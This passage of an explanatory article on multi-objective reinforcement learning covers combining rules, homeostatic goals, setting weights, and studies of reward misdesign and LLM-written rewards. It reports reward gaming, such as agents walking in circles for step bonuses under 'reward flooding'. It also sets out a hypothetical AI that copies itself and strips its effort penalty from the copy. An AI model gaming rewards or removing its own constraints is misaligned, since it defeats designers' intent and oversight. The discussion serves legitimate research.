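That limit matters because a robot allowed to act at random can do better than B. The earlier coin toss between A and C averages (5, 5), which beats B's (4, 4) on both goals. With a biased coin, the robot can reach any other point on the line between A and C.

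The same holds for any two policies. If the robot can achieve two sets of average totals, it can also achieve any set on the straight line between them. The achievable outcomes therefore form a *convex* set, which has no dents. Every outcome on its Pareto front is best for some choice of weights, so a designer who cares only about averages can find them all by searching with weighted sums. A policy that randomises afresh in each state can achieve the same averages as a coin toss before the run, because average totals depend only on how often the robot takes each action in each state, and such a policy can match the frequencies of any mixture. Haoye Lu and colleagues analysed this case in 2023.

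Still, the reward does not favour an even mixture of A and C at w = 0.5, because A, C and every mixture of the two score exactly 5. At w = 0.51, A scores highest. Training will therefore produce A or C, and the designer has to find both and then choose the odds of the coin separately. Ding and colleagues describe the method as using weighted sums to collect a set of policies and then combining them.

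The convexity reply works for a company that judges its robot on the average criterion and accepts random behaviour. A delivery firm that only has to meet yearly averages for cost and speed might be in that position. The reply fails under the per-run criterion, because each run is still either reckless or idle. Mixing inside a run can help if the run is long and the robot can switch behaviour many times, since the totals then tend to even out. It can't help a patient who gets one course of treatment, or a regulator who requires the same response to the same situation every time.

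### Rules that select the balanced policy

To get B from a robot that doesn't toss coins, the designer needs a curved rule, meaning one that is not a weighted sum. Several are in common use. Here x stands for deliveries and y for safety:

| Rule | Score | A (10, 0) | B (4, 4) | C (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5x + 0.5y | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Worst goal | the lower of x and y | 0 | 4 | 0 |
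| Chebyshev, target (10, 10) | −(largest gap + 0.01 × sum of gaps) | −10.1 | −6.12 | −10.1 |
| Threshold | x if y is at least 4, otherwise x − 100 | −90 | 4 | 0 |
| Diminishing returns | ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y) | 2.40 | 3.22 | 2.40 |

All four curved rules rank B first, but they don't always give the same ranking. A policy with totals of (20, 3) would beat B under diminishing returns, with a score of 4.43, but lose to B under the other three rules.

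The worst-goal rule is the strictest. It gives no credit for improving anything except the weakest goal, so (4, 9) ties with (4, 4). The *Chebyshev* rule fixes this. The designer picks a target rᵢ for each goal, and the score is

−(max wᵢ|rᵢ − Vᵢ| + ε Σ wᵢ|rᵢ − Vᵢ|)

The first part is the largest weighted gap between a total and its target. The second part is the sum of all the gaps multiplied by a small number ε, which is enough to break ties. With ε at 0.01, (4, 9) scores −6.07 and beats B. The weights still matter. If the company doubles the weight on deliveries, A scores −10.1 and B scores −12.18, so the reckless robot wins again.

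Threshold rules suit a company that has a definite minimum in mind, but scores jump at the threshold. If the company raises its safety minimum from 4 to 4.5, B's score falls from 4 to −96 and the idle policy C comes first. An agent's estimates are never exact, so it can also put a policy on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose a policy's true totals are (6, 3.8). If the agent overestimates its safety by 0.3, it scores the policy at 6 and prefers it to B, although the true score is −94. Ding and colleagues point out that under a weighted sum, a small error in the estimates can only lead the agent to a policy that scores slightly below the best one.

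Diminishing returns avoid the jump, because each extra unit simply counts for less than the one before. Going from 0 to 1 delivery adds 0.69 to the score, and going from 9 to 10 adds 0.10. *Soft maximin* rules combine this with a strong aversion to losses. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, put each goal's value through a function and add the results. Their most successful function is

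f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

This rule scores positive totals the same way as the diminishing-returns rule, but it scores negative totals with 1 − e^(−x). A safety total of −3 therefore scores −19.1, and the robot would need more than 190 million deliveries to offset it. A simpler version uses 1 − e^(−x) for all totals, which leaves the scores for losses unchanged but gives very little weight to gains. Going from 4 deliveries to 10 adds only 0.02 to the score.

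These functions depend heavily on where the designer puts zero. Under a weighted sum, subtracting 10 from every safety total changes no ranking. Under soft maximin, the same subtraction would change A's safety total from 0 to −10 and A's score to roughly −22,000. The designer has to decide what level of safety counts as neither good nor bad, and for many goals nobody knows what that level is.

### Goals with a right amount

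All the rules so far assume that more of each goal is better, or at least no worse. But some goals have a right amount. For example, a courier's chilled compartment should be at 4°C, and 0°C is as bad as 8°C. In biology, *homeostasis* is the process by which a body keeps its temperature or water content in a safe range, and AI researchers also use the word for goals like this.

A common formula penalises the squared distance from each set point:

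−Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

Squaring the errors penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total. If two compartments are each 3 degrees off, the penalty is 9 + 9 = 18. If one is exactly right and the other is 6 degrees off, the penalty is 36. A weighted sum of the raw temperatures could not produce this effect, because it would reward heating or cooling without limit.

### What curved rules cost

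Curved rules are harder to train with because a Markov reward on the original states generally can't reproduce them, as the earlier examples showed. The usual fix is to add the running totals to the state.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example of why the agent needs to know its running totals. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. In the second step, the agent chooses between the same two rewards. Under the worst-goal rule, applied to each run, it should choose the reward for the goal that received nothing in the first step. An agent that knows its running totals scores 4 every time, while one that knows only the current state guesses wrong half the time and averages 2.

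They point out that an agent with running totals needs reward measurements for as long as it operates, which the field had overlooked. An ordinary agent needs them only while it learns, so engineers can then switch off the measuring equipment. Continuing to measure rewards is easy in a video game or in online trading, but much harder for robots trained with thermal cameras, motion-capture systems or accelerometers that exist only in the laboratory. If the courier's safety score came from cameras on the ceiling of a test warehouse, the robot won't know its safety total on the street.

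Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict the rewards, but using it only after the agent has been trained can make the results worse. In their example, the model would predict (2, 2) for the first step, the average of the two possibilities, and the agent would again guess and average 2. If another first step always leads to totals of (3, 3), the agent should take that one and score 3, but it will learn to do so only if it trains with the predicted rewards from the beginning.

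Set points can avoid most of this difficulty. If the penalty depends on the compartment's current temperature, the robot can read that from a thermometer at each step, and the squared error is an ordinary Markov reward that can be summed over steps. The difficulty arises when the designer applies the curve to something that accumulates over a run, such as total deliveries.

An agent that doesn't keep running totals can also make inconsistent choices. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) shows this with a Chebyshev rule and a two-step task. The first step always gives a reward of (1, 0), and the second gives either (2, 20) or (3, 1). The targets are 3.5 and 20, the weights are 1 and 1/19, and there is no tie-breaking term.

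| Judged from | Taking (2, 20) | Taking (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The start | −0.5 | −1 |
| The second step | −1.5 | −1 |

At the start, the best plan is to take (2, 20). But at the second step, an agent that counts only future rewards prefers (3, 1). Also counting the (1, 0) it has already received would remove the conflict.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ask which combining rules guarantee that a best policy exists. Their results cover the average criterion and problems with finitely many states and actions. If the rule is continuous, so that tiny changes in the totals never make the score jump, a best policy exists for any given starting state. Threshold rules don't have this guarantee, although a best policy may still exist. In the paper's example of a rule with no best policy, two actions give rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the score is 1/|x − y|, or 0 when x = y. The agent can always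 improve by moving its odds of choosing each action closer to even, but it scores 0 if they are exactly even.

A second theorem shows that one policy is best from every state at once if the rule is a weighted sum, plus an optional constant, passed through a function that always increases. An increasing function never changes the order of scores, so any such rule ranks policies exactly as a plain weighted sum does and would never select B. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so other rules may work in particular environments.

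They also find that even when no formula captures a designer's ranking, such as a strict priority order, the designer can sometimes write a formula with the same best outcomes. Their construction gives a positive score to the best outcome from each state and 0 to everything else, so the designer must already know the best outcomes to use it.

### Space Traders

Running totals don't solve everything on the average criterion when chance affects where the agent ends up. The standard test of this is a small problem called Space Traders. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take an indirect route, which is slow and always works, a direct route, which works 90% of the time, or a teleporter, which is instant and works 85% of the time. The company wants the fastest policy that succeeds on at least 88% of trips. These four of the nine possible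 policies matter most:

| Out | Back | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |

The right policy is to take the direct route out and the indirect route back. Ding and colleagues trained 20 agents with a version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. After 20,000 practice trips each, only one agent had found the right policy. Thirteen chose the indirect route out and the direct route back, which is equally reliable but much slower. When the researchers reduced the noise in the estimates by letting the agents learn in smaller and smaller steps, all 20 settled on that same wrong policy.

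The agent makes its mistake at planet B, where it considers only the second leg because the ship has already survived the first. The direct route has a 90% chance of success, which meets the 88% requirement, and it is faster, so the agent takes it. But the requirement covers all trips, including those that failed before reaching B, and two direct legs succeed only 81% of the time. Since the agent always goes direct from B, it can meet the requirement only by taking the indirect route on the first leg.

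Ding and colleagues tried three repairs, with the smaller and smaller learning steps throughout, and tested them on altered versions of the problem. The table gives the number of agents out of 20 that found the right policy:

| Method | Original problem | Time costs of the two legs swapped | Extra stop on the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| Penalty for each lost ship | 20 | not reported | 0 |
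| Statistics on all trips | 20 | 0 | not reported |
| Choosing a whole policy before leaving | 20 | 19 | 20 |

The penalty works in the original problem because an agent at B can tell from its expected running total how risky the first leg was. The extra stop removes that information. The only reliable method treats each complete policy as a single choice, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. With three actions per state, two states give 9 policies and ten states give 59,049. Even this method needs low noise. With a constant learning rate, it found the right policy in 14, 13 and 10 of 20 attempts.

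These results are a serious warning about using curved rules with the average criterion, but they depend on a ban on random choice. Ding and colleagues considered only deterministic policies because some applications allow nothing else. If the company lets the ship randomise, it can teleport out and return indirectly on 80% of trips, and take the indirect route both ways on the other 20%. The success rate is then exactly 88% and the average time is 11.2, compared with 14.5 for the "right" policy. An ordinary algorithm can find both policies in this mix with a weighted sum. If a success is worth 90 units of time, each of them scores 68, while the "right" policy scores 66.5 because it lies in a dent. The designer should therefore ask whether random choice is acceptable before adopting a curved rule.

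### Tests of soft maximin

Smith and colleagues tested their functions in four small grid worlds where an agent must do a task while avoiding a side effect. In BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor. It can carry two at a time, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile between the ends. Each bottle left on the floor subtracts 50 points from a performance score hidden from the agent. The team compared its functions with a threshold rule, which prioritizes avoiding side effects up to a set level. Each agent trained for 5,000 runs, and the team repeated every test 100 times. In BreakableBottles, agents using the logarithmic soft maximin function learned faster than those using the threshold rule.

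Later experiments by the same team suggest why. Under the threshold rule, an agent that was still exploring sometimes got into situations where every way of finishing the job looked too risky, and it stopped making progress. Some of these agents stalled after about 2,000 runs and caught up only after about 4,000. A soft function always gives some weight to finishing the job.

Soft maximin's advantage over the threshold rule was mostly that it learned faster. By the end of training, the two rules performed equally well in three of the four worlds, and soft maximin did badly in the fourth, a box-pushing puzzle. The team also multiplied the side-effect rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100, expecting soft maximin to cope better. It beat the threshold rule in 5 of 16 cases and lost in 2. Faster learning is valuable for a robot that trains among people because it makes fewer mistakes during training,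 but these worlds have only a handful of squares, so the result may not carry over to real robots.

Another of the later experiments shows how much the exact curve matters. An agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. When a visit to the gold was worth 16 times as much as a visit to the food, the agent using the logarithmic function spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps at the gold and had slightly less food and drink as a result. The agent using the exponential function, which nearly ignores gains, spent 40 steps there. Both functions count as soft maximin, so a designer who chose one only for that reason could get either behaviour.

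### Tests of homeostatic goals

It is easy to write down the goal of having the right amount of something, but training an agent to pursue it has proved much harder. Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built a set of tasks on a grid of 5 by 5 usable squares. In some, the agent only has to collect food. Others penalise it for having too little or too much food, add drink with the same limits, or add gold and silver, which the agent should collect in balance. In the sharing task, two agents depend on one food tile and earn points for letting each other eat.

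Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms, each with three kinds of neural network, for about a million steps, and repeated this 100 times. The tests also included GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, an agent that moved at random, and an agent with hand-written rules. When the layout changed between training and testing, the average scores were:

| Task | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
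|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink within limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and drink within limits, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
| Sharing food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best trained agents were nearly perfect when more food was always better, but no better than random when the food had a limit. Keeping the same layout throughout raised the best score on food within limits somewhat, to −72.91. The hand-written rules did well, so the tasks are possible. The agents also failed with a single limited goal, where there was nothing to balance, which points to the learning algorithms more than to any rule for combining goals. The algorithms were standard versions with no special preparation for such goals, and the language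 model had only one trial per task.

Another task shows how a score can mislead. Food grew back more slowly when little was left, and the random agent scored highest, with 9.04 compared with 0.64 for the hand-written rules. It did well because it took so long to find the food that the food had time to spread across the map, not because it was trying to conserve it.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map to see whether language models could manage such goals when they only had to name a number. At each of 100 steps, the model read its current levels, its rewards and the full history, then decided how much to consume. The level also moved at random, and whenever it was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance. The model saw separate rewards for different goals and no combined score. The researchers ran each task 10 times with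 GPT-4o mini and 10 times with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic.

Both models mostly succeeded with one level. With two independent levels, some runs went well for a long time and then failed. In one, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second level when that was already too high, although it only needed to consume nothing and wait for the level to fall. It finished 227 units above the target, by which point it was losing 2,270 points a step and gaining 1 point for each unit it consumed. In another run, it increased the amount by 5 almost every time it added to that level, reached 325 units in a single step and ended nearly 11,000 units above the target.

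A separate task tested diminishing returns. At each step, the model divided up to 10 units between two stocks that started at 110 and 120, and it could see the running totals. Its reward for each stock was the rise in the logarithm of that stock's total, which follows the earlier method of rewarding a rise in utility. It also received a penalty if the stocks drifted apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, then put everything into the first stock from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 and 154. It earned 254 points from the logarithms, while an even split would have earned about 337, and the imbalance penalty on the last step alone was 460. An explicit instruction to balance the two stocks improved performance, but some runs still failed in the same way.

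Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers, so that a few increases in a row lead to more. Their training may also have combined several rewards by simple addition, which often makes it best to pursue one goal and drop the rest. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the paper gives examples of failures without saying how often each occurred. Both models date from 2024 and are several generations old. They also only read these rewards as text and never trained on them, so the results are weak evidence of what training with a curved reward would do. The results show that a model can behave sensibly for dozens of steps before it fails, which a short test would miss.

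### Objections to homeostatic goals

Supporters of homeostatic goals argue that, besides helping to balance the goals, a limit on every goal gives a system less reason to do anything extreme, because it can reach a point where it has enough.

Critics answer that limiting the goal doesn't limit how much effort an agent may put into making sure it has met the goal. Suppose an AI gets 1 point if a bin holds exactly 100 paperclips, and it is already 99.99% sure that it does. Building a fortress around the bin might raise that to 99.9999%, which would add 0.000099 points on average. A small penalty for effort would outweigh that gain. But the AI could copy its program, delete the effort penalty from the copy and leave the copy to guard the bin.

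One reply is that making such a copy has a downside for the agent, because the agent should be accountable for whatever the copy does. Supporters add that a properly designed agent would have many goals. Guarding the bin would bring diminishing returns, and any harm the fortress did to other goals would count against building it. Supporters also claim only that homeostasis is one of several necessary properties. These answers are reasonable, but they rely on the designer having scored the harm done by copies and fortresses, which is the kind of thing designers forget. A more modest defence is that set points suit systems of roughly human ability that can't easily copy themselves.

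Supporters also acknowledge that agents seeking only enough may lose out to rivals seeking as much as possible, and that someone could manipulate an agent by pushing one of its levels far from the target. Under squared penalties, a single level 20 units off target adds a penalty of 400, while four levels each 5 units off add 100 in total, so the agent would neglect those four to correct the single level.

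A badly chosen set point can do the same damage without an attacker. Suppose the company sets the chilled compartment to 4°C, but on hot days the cooler can't get below 8°C. On those days the robot always incurs a penalty, which it can reduce only by other means, such as keeping the lid shut and not delivering the parcels.

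## Setting the weights

The weighted sum, the Chebyshev rule and the squared penalties for set points all require the designer to choose weights. A weight sets how much gain on one goal makes up for a loss on another, so it is meaningless without the units used to measure both.

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose the courier company wants to avoid delay and collisions. It subtracts 1 point for each minute of delay and 1,000 points for each collision, so one collision costs as much as 1,000 minutes of delay. Two policies are available:

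| Policy | Delay per day | Collisions per day | Score with delay in minutes | Score with delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 10 minutes | 0.05 | −60 | −650 |
| Careful | 40 minutes | 0.01 | −50 | −2,410 |

The careful policy ranks first. Then an engineer installs a timer that counts seconds, without changing the weights. A collision now reduces the reward as much as 1,000 seconds of delay, or just under 17 minutes, so the brisk policy ranks first. Nobody decided that collisions should matter less, and the program runs without an error.

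Automatic rescaling can have the same effect and is harder to notice. Some training programs divide each component by its range to give them all a similar size. If delay ranges up to 100 minutes a day in testing and collisions range up to 0.1, equal weights on the rescaled components make a collision worth 1,000 minutes of delay. At a busier site where delay ranges up to 300 minutes, the same weights make it worth 3,000. Developers who train language models on several rewards face the same problem. Multiplying every component by the same number is safer because it preserves the exchange rates, though it can still affect how well an algorithm learns.

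A designer can work out a weight from a choice that the company finds difficult. Moving from the brisk policy to the careful one adds 30 minutes of delay and prevents 0.04 collisions, or 750 minutes per collision prevented. If the company is indifferent between the two policies, preventing a collision is worth 750 minutes of delay to it. If it clearly prefers the careful policy, preventing a collision is worth more, and further questions can narrow the range.

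Questions about small risks are easier to answer than questions about certain harm. Few managers will say how much delay would justify hitting someone, but they may agree to 20 minutes of delay to remove a 1% chance of a collision. That answer implies 2,000 minutes per collision. If the same managers were indifferent between the brisk and careful policies, no single weight fits both of their answers. They should then reconsider the answers or give up the weighted sum.

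*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests pricing every outcome in money, so that a designer can add the terms without separate weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes removing a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. Breaking a traffic law is harder to price, because the penalties include lost time and prison as well as fines, and they leave out the cost to everyone else. The prices still act as weights, but people outside the project can check them.

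No weight can fix a component that measures the wrong thing. Knox and colleagues consider scoring a taxi's progress by the fraction of the route it covers. A taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. They would much rather use the second taxi, but the two would get the same progress score whatever weight it had.

### What a larger weight does

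Hayes and colleagues warn that a designer who wants twice as much power from a plant can't just double the reward for power, because outcomes don't rise in proportion to weights. Some invented numbers for their reservoir show why. Each policy's score is its power output times the power weight, minus the farmers' water shortage:

| Policy | Power | Shortage | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 | Weight 8 |
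|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save water | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Compromise | 14 | 6 | 8 | 22 | 50 | 106 |
| Run the turbines freely | 16 | 20 | −4 | 12 | 44 | 108 |

Doubling the weight once raises the best policy's power output by 40%. Doubling it again changes nothing, and a third doubling adds another 14% while more than tripling the shortage. No weight can double the original output, because no available policy produces more than 16.

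A designer rarely has such a table and works by trial and error instead. Hayes and colleagues call this semi-blind, since each attempt reveals one policy and the designer stops at the first acceptable one without knowing what else was possible. They cite two studies of a clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second compared policies from several rules and settings for combining the two goals, and found some that were better than the first study's.

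### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers to see how researchers had chosen rewards for self-driving cars. They studied 10 of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. All eight teams that described their design process had started with a weighted sum, then changed its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

Only 1 of the 10 papers fully stated its reward, its discount factor, the conditions that ended a run and the length of a time step. These details affect the trade-off. For example, if a reward subtracts a point at every step, halving the step length doubles the penalty per minute.

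The audit led to eight checks that a designer can make without training anything, apart from the one for loopholes. Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning:

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of for results |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two runs the opposite way from almost everyone |
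| Risk tolerance | The reward favours a gamble that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | A trained agent keeps doing something unwanted that earns reward, such as driving in circles |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no term |
| Double counting | Two terms cover the same harm, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Trial and error | The designer changed the reward to make training go better |
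| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem |

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

The risk check needs one more outcome, a safe trip. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50. This reward passes the preference check. To find how much risk it tolerates, let p be the chance of a safe trip at which driving and parking score the same:

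0 = 10p − 50(1 − p)

The solution is p = 5/6, or five safe trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues convert this to a distance by multiplying the length of a trip by p/(1 − p) + 0.5, where the 0.5 accounts for the half trip driven before the crash. For 10 km trips, this gives 55 km per collision. A car that averages more than that between crashes scores higher by driving than by staying in the garage.

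The same calculation can set the weight. If the company wants a car to stay parked unless it can average 500,000 km between crashes, that means about 50,000 safe trips per crash, so the penalty for a crash has to be about 500,000 points.

Under all nine rewards, a car could crash more often than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score higher by driving than by parking. Under the strictest reward, driving and parking scored the same for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver, by a rough estimate of how often these drivers crash.

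These results don't mean that anyone was about to put such cars on the road. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and the calculation leaves out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. Small penalties also have a practical purpose, since an agent that still drives badly may respond to a severe penalty by learning never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value. Either way, the designer has to know the true value and keep it separate from whatever helps training.

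At least 13 of the 19 papers used *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to help. Eight of those 13 were studied closely, and none of the eight explicitly separated these added rewards from the real goal. In the racing game, the reward kept the cars near the centre of the track, so they failed to take the best line.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

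Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm used to test it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. They then studied the consequences in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, where the agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible not hungry. Food is in one corner and water in another, the agent can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

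Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how much time the agents spent not hungry throughout training. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of those rewards, agents averaged 232,055 of a million steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 under another.

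Because the scores cover the whole of training, a reward that is slow to produce the right behaviour gets a low rank. The correlations therefore reflect how well an agent learns from a reward more than whether the reward specifies the right behaviour.

Booth and colleagues examined the second question more directly in a study of 30 people, mostly doctoral students with experience of reinforcement learning. Participants had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The researchers then calculated the best policy for each reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners.

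One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. The numbers look like a reasonable ranking of the situations, apart from the order of the middle two, but the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. Rewards add up over time, and an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at almost every step, while one that sets out for the food risks −1 a step if it becomes thirsty on the way. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would accumulate.

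Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards to an algorithm. This figure is less convincing because they counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier attempt did much better than the final one under any of three standard algorithms, even if the final reward did better under the other two. The finding that about half the rewards were wrong doesn't depend on that definition, and it is more worrying because the task had only one goal and four numbers to set.

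### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

By 2023, then, researchers had good evidence that the usual practice goes wrong and little evidence about what would help. Muslimani and colleagues have since tested one aid, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks some runs, or gambles between runs, and the designer checks how far the reward agrees:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

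P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

A fourth option in the driving example is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. It averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The four options make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

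The coefficient counts every disagreement equally. Here the only disagreement is about whether to take a car out with a 10% chance of crashing, but a trivial one would also give 0.67. A designer should also look at which pairs disagree.

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When they saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents in 65% of cases. When they also saw each reward's coefficient, this rose to 93%, and their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. The conditions were favourable, however, because the "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, so it contained no mistakes and took nobody any time to produce.

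In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners a harder task. They had to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags, using a person's choices between pairs of landings as a guide. Six saw the coefficient after every change and five did not. Agents trained with the first group's rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group. The first group also reported a 30% lower workload, though they made only slightly fewer adjustments to the weights, averaging 44 compared with 50. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

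The 2026 paper therefore also presents a way to adjust the weights automatically, called Soft-TAC. It replaces the count of agreements with a smooth approximation, which a standard optimiser can increase by changing the weights. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with weights learned from 148 comparisons reached the pad 70% of the time. The figure was 50% with the usual method of learning from comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance, and 100% with the simulator's own reward.

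Soft-TAC also learned two driving styles for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For an aggressive style, it set the overtaking weight to 2.7 and the collision penalty close to zero. For a timid style, it set the overtaking weight to zero and the collision penalty to 2.4. The game's default reward used 0.5 for both. Timid cars collided less often than cars trained with the default reward and finished further back.

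The paper proves that, in an idealised limit and with error-free comparisons, the best solutions under Soft-TAC are exactly the rewards that agree with every comparison. The proof assumes that the designer's chosen form of reward includes at least one such reward. If a company prefers the balanced courier policy B to both A and C, no weighted sum of the two totals agrees with both preferences. The optimiser will still return weights, and a coefficient below 1 on the company's own comparisons may be the only sign that something is wrong.

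### Rewards written by language models

Designers can also ask a language model to write the reward as code. They then train an agent with it and send the results back to the model for another attempt. This automates trial and error but doesn't change the kind of reward much. Most of these programs are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026).

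Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied faults in reward code. One of the most damaging was *reward flooding*, in which small bonuses at every step outweigh the reward for finishing the task. In one puzzle, an agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward that included 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the puzzle about 5% of the time.

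If finishing earns 1 point, so do 50 steps of walking, and finishing also ends the bonuses. This is easy to miss, and the participant whose agent drank forever had made much the same mistake when setting weights by hand.

There is a known way to add bonuses without this risk. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

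γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, an agent that walks in a circle gains nothing, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. With a discount, the bonuses over an endless run add up to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does, so they can't change which policy is best. A one-time bonus for picking up the key also prevents flooding, but it can still change the best policy. The language models in Wang and colleagues' study could write any bonus, so their rewards weren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

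Wang and colleagues tried to repair faulty rewards by training an agent briefly, diagnosing the fault and asking the model for a new version. Most of their experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The table gives the average success rate over 10 attempts:

| Task | No added reward | First version | Repaired version | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
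| Corridor with a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Repair helped a great deal in the first two tasks, but in the last two the agent did best with no added reward. The diagnosis itself may have contributed little to the improvement. When the model received only a general list of common faults and the agent's scores, the results were 87.6% and 70.7% in the first two tasks, and the remaining gaps could be due to chance. In a later comparison of three language models, the prompts for the first versions already included the list and a full description of the program's interface, and none of the six tests showed a reliable benefit from repair.

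The automatic test for flooding also raised false alarms. It flagged any reward under which agents scored above 0.5 on average but succeeded less than 20% of the time, which can also happen while an agent is still learning. In a small rerun of the corridor task, removing this test raised success from 71% to 100%. A designer can get much of the benefit with less computation by calculating, before training, what an agent would earn by repeating each bonus until time runs out.

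### The case for fixed weights

The strongest evidence for simple weighted sums comes from multi-task learning, where one neural network learns several tasks at once. The network is trained to reduce a *loss*, a measure of error, for each task, and the simplest method is to add the losses. Researchers have worried that the tasks would pull the network in conflicting directions, so they have built specialised optimisers that rebalance the tasks during training.

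*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these optimisers with a plain unweighted sum. No optimiser consistently beat the plain sum once it had the standard safeguards against overfitting and instability. This held for image recognition and for reinforcement learning on sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. With 50 tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with each of three specialised methods. The researchers rescaled the rewards before learning from them. They suspect that the plain sum looked worse in an earlier study because that study didn't rescale its rewards.

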